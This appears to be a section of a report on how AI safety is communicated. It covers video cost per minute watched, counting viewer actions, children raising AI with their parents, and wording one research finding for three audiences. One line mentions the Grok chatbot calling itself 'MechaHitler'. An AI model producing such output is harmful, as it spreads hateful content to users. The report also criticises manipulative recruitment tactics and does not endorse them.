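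*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* describes Frame, a residential fellowship for creators, which chose 11 of more than 150 applicants in early 2026 and is based in San Francisco. Its founders hoped to find, among others, a blogger who could speak to Generation Z.

80,000 Hours has reported on its channel, AI in Context, in unusual detail. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos* (2025) covers a film about the *AI 2027* scenario and one about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The team had expected the first film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

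| By December 2025 | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per minute watched | 0.2 cents | 0.7 cents |

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the second video has passed three million views, so its cost per minute has fallen a little since. Both videos are cheap compared with advertising on YouTube. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), calculated that such advertising buys about eight minutes of attention per dollar, excluding production costs. The two videos got about 525 and 145 minutes per dollar.

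The team credits the story, the cinematic look and its presenter, Aric Floyd, a former actor who knows the subject well. Support from Hank Green, a science presenter with a huge following, seems to have mattered less. The team saw no clear rise in views after he told his audience to watch the MechaHitler film twice, though many new subscribers said they had come because of him.

But the value of a minute depends on who is watching and what they do next. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour of video could be worth from a third to a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. Abramovitch and Chen tried to account for this by multiplying minutes watched by scores for audience quality, how well the message came across and how much the evaluator agreed with it. The scores are personal judgements that can differ by a factor of ten or more, so two reasonable people could rank the same channels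 in opposite orders.

Michaël Trazzi, who posts short AI safety clips on TikTok, replied that Abramovitch had underestimated how long people watched them by a factor of about ten. Using TikTok's data and Abramovitch's cost figure, Trazzi calculated 160 minutes of viewing per dollar instead of 18.

### Who watches, and what they do afterwards

In Manifund's *Grow an AI Safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, Trazzi asked donors to fund his clips partly because long YouTube videos miss younger people, who get their information from TikTok. He later reported that 88% of his audience was over 25 and 61% was over 35. This is only one channel, but it shows that a platform popular with young people doesn't guarantee a young audience. TikTok chooses what to show each person, and it may have shown these clips more to people in their forties because they watched for longer. 80,000 Hours says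 it lacks good data on who watches its films, so it's unclear whether the most successful AI risk videos reach many young people.

Trazzi also argues, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, that funders should count actions instead of minutes. His example is a May 2025 video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that asked viewers to email their representatives with a tool that takes 17 seconds and hardly talked about anything else. It produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 25 per thousand views. A much more polished film by Rational Animations promoted the same tool to 1.4 million viewers and, Trazzi believes, produced far fewer emails. If so, it produced fewer than 1.5 per thousand viewers.

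This fits Witte's model, because the smaller channel gave viewers one easy thing to do. Its subscribers may also have been unusually committed, and one person may have sent several emails. Trazzi does not think every video should end with an appeal. He needed an interview, the original text and two videos before he properly understood *AI 2027*, so a film that leads to no immediate action may still help someone act later.

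*Stop chasing views*, a guide for creators by the founder of an online AI safety course, also recommends measuring clicks. More worryingly, it suggests attracting people who are anxious about work with a free half-hour course on which jobs AI will replace last, then introducing the risk of extinction. It also describes using a quiz about deepfakes to collect people's email addresses and "reel them in". A course on jobs can mention extinction openly, but if it hides its purpose, it takes advantage of the worry that led people to sign up. Teenagers are easier to mislead than adults, and a field that asks AI companies to be honest would lose credibility if it were caught misleading people.

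Evidence that videos lead to applications is mostly anecdotal. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco co-working space and a weekly social event, which AI safety creators they watched. They repeatedly named Robert Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. The survey probably missed most people who watched his videos but chose other careers, because they don't go to those places. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) says it cut spending on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships after studying their impact, although it launched its own video programme in the same period.

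A video could be worthwhile even if very few views lead to applications. If one view in 100,000 of the *AI 2027* film led to an application to a programme such as SPAR, that would be 89 applications at about $1,800 each. Whether that is good value depends on how many of the applications were strong, since SPAR already turns away most of its applicants. Programmes could learn a lot by asking applicants their age and where they first heard of AI safety, and by giving each video its own link. To find out whether a video caused the applications, 80,000 Hours could advertise it in a randomly chosen half of a list of university towns and compare how many people apply from each half.

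### Children who change their parents' minds

The messenger may be someone the audience already knows. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s that found voters were influenced mainly by conversations with well-informed people around them. Many adults live with a teenager who knows more about AI than anyone else at home.

*Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of influence in North Carolina. Pupils aged about 10 to 14 learned how climate change affected local wildlife, did a practical outdoor project and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. Other pupils had their usual lessons. The researchers surveyed 238 pupils and 292 parents before and after, and the parents whose children took the climate lessons became more concerned than the others. Fathers and conservative parents,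 who started out least concerned, changed the most. Daughters seemed especially persuasive.

The interview probably mattered because it gave families a reason to talk without requiring a child to win an argument. Parents may also be less likely to suspect a political motive in a daughter than in a campaigner. But the study measured concern, and Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment suggests that concern may not lead to much effort. The families also came from one state and had all agreed to take part.

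AI has some advantages over climate change as a subject for children to raise with their parents. Under-30s are far more likely than older people to use chatbots, so parents have more reason to believe a child who explains what chatbots can do. Parents' views also have room to change, because concern about AI has fallen since 2023 among 50- to 64-year-olds, and many parents of teenagers are about that age or slightly younger.

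Other differences suggest the effect would be smaller for AI. Climate change sharply divides American parties, and the largest gains came from parents on the sceptical side. AI has no such large group of political sceptics to win over. Pupils could also see changes in local wildlife, but the AI they encounter is a chatbot that helps with homework. They might talk to their parents about cheating, which would be useful but would tell the parents little about catastrophic risk.

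Schools could run a trial by randomly choosing which classes get AI lessons this year and which get them next year. For homework, pupils could test a chatbot with a parent, find a mistake it makes confidently and discuss where such a mistake would matter. Researchers would survey parents before the lessons and some months afterwards, and offer them something concrete to do, such as attending a school meeting on AI rules. Parents should know the purpose from the start. Schools can reasonably teach lessons that help families think about AI, but not lessons designed to turn children into campaigners against their parents' views.

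### One finding for three readers

Writers can easily change what a message claims when they adapt it to an audience. A reader of the AI in Context retrospective complained that the *AI 2027* film left out important caveats, including how much the scenario depends on its authors' judgement. Viewers who don't know this may think the forecast is an established finding.

Communicators can change their vocabulary and starting point without changing the facts. The example below uses Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with human experts and gives the range of uncertainty in hours of chip time.

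| Reader | Wording |
|---|---|
| A 16-year-old | Researchers gave an AI model and some human experts the same eight problems about making AI work better. Another AI wrote the code for both sides. The model typically needed about 17 hours on a powerful chip to get as far as the best person got in 40. Eight problems isn't many, so the true figure could be different, but it is very likely between 9 and 35 hours. Every problem had a quick way to score an answer, and neither side came up with anything new. |
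| A senior engineer | On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 typically matched the best human expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours on the same chip (95% confidence interval about 9 to 35, wide because there were only eight tasks). A separate coding agent implemented the experiments for both. Each task had a fast, reliable metric, and no submission from either side contained a component new to the literature. |
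| A retired voter | AI companies employ experts to work out how to improve their systems. Researchers tested whether an AI model could do part of that job, using eight problems, with a second AI writing the code for the model and the experts alike. The model typically needed about 17 hours on a powerful computer chip to match what the best expert did in 40. With so few problems the figure is rough, but it is very likely between 9 and 35 hours. Every answer was quick to score, and neither the model nor the experts produced a new idea. |

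An editor would be most tempted to cut the last sentence of each version, because it makes the result less exciting. Without it, the teenager might conclude that no research will be left for her to do, and the voter might conclude that AI can already replace scientists. A writer can add a reason to care, such as a choice of degree for the teenager or a question the voter could ask a candidate, but should put it in a separate sentence so that readers can reject the advice and still accept the fact.

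Nobody has tested these three versions. A writer could test them by giving each to 20 people from its intended audience and asking how many hours the model might really have needed and whether it had to invent anything. If the groups give different answers, the wording has changed the claim.
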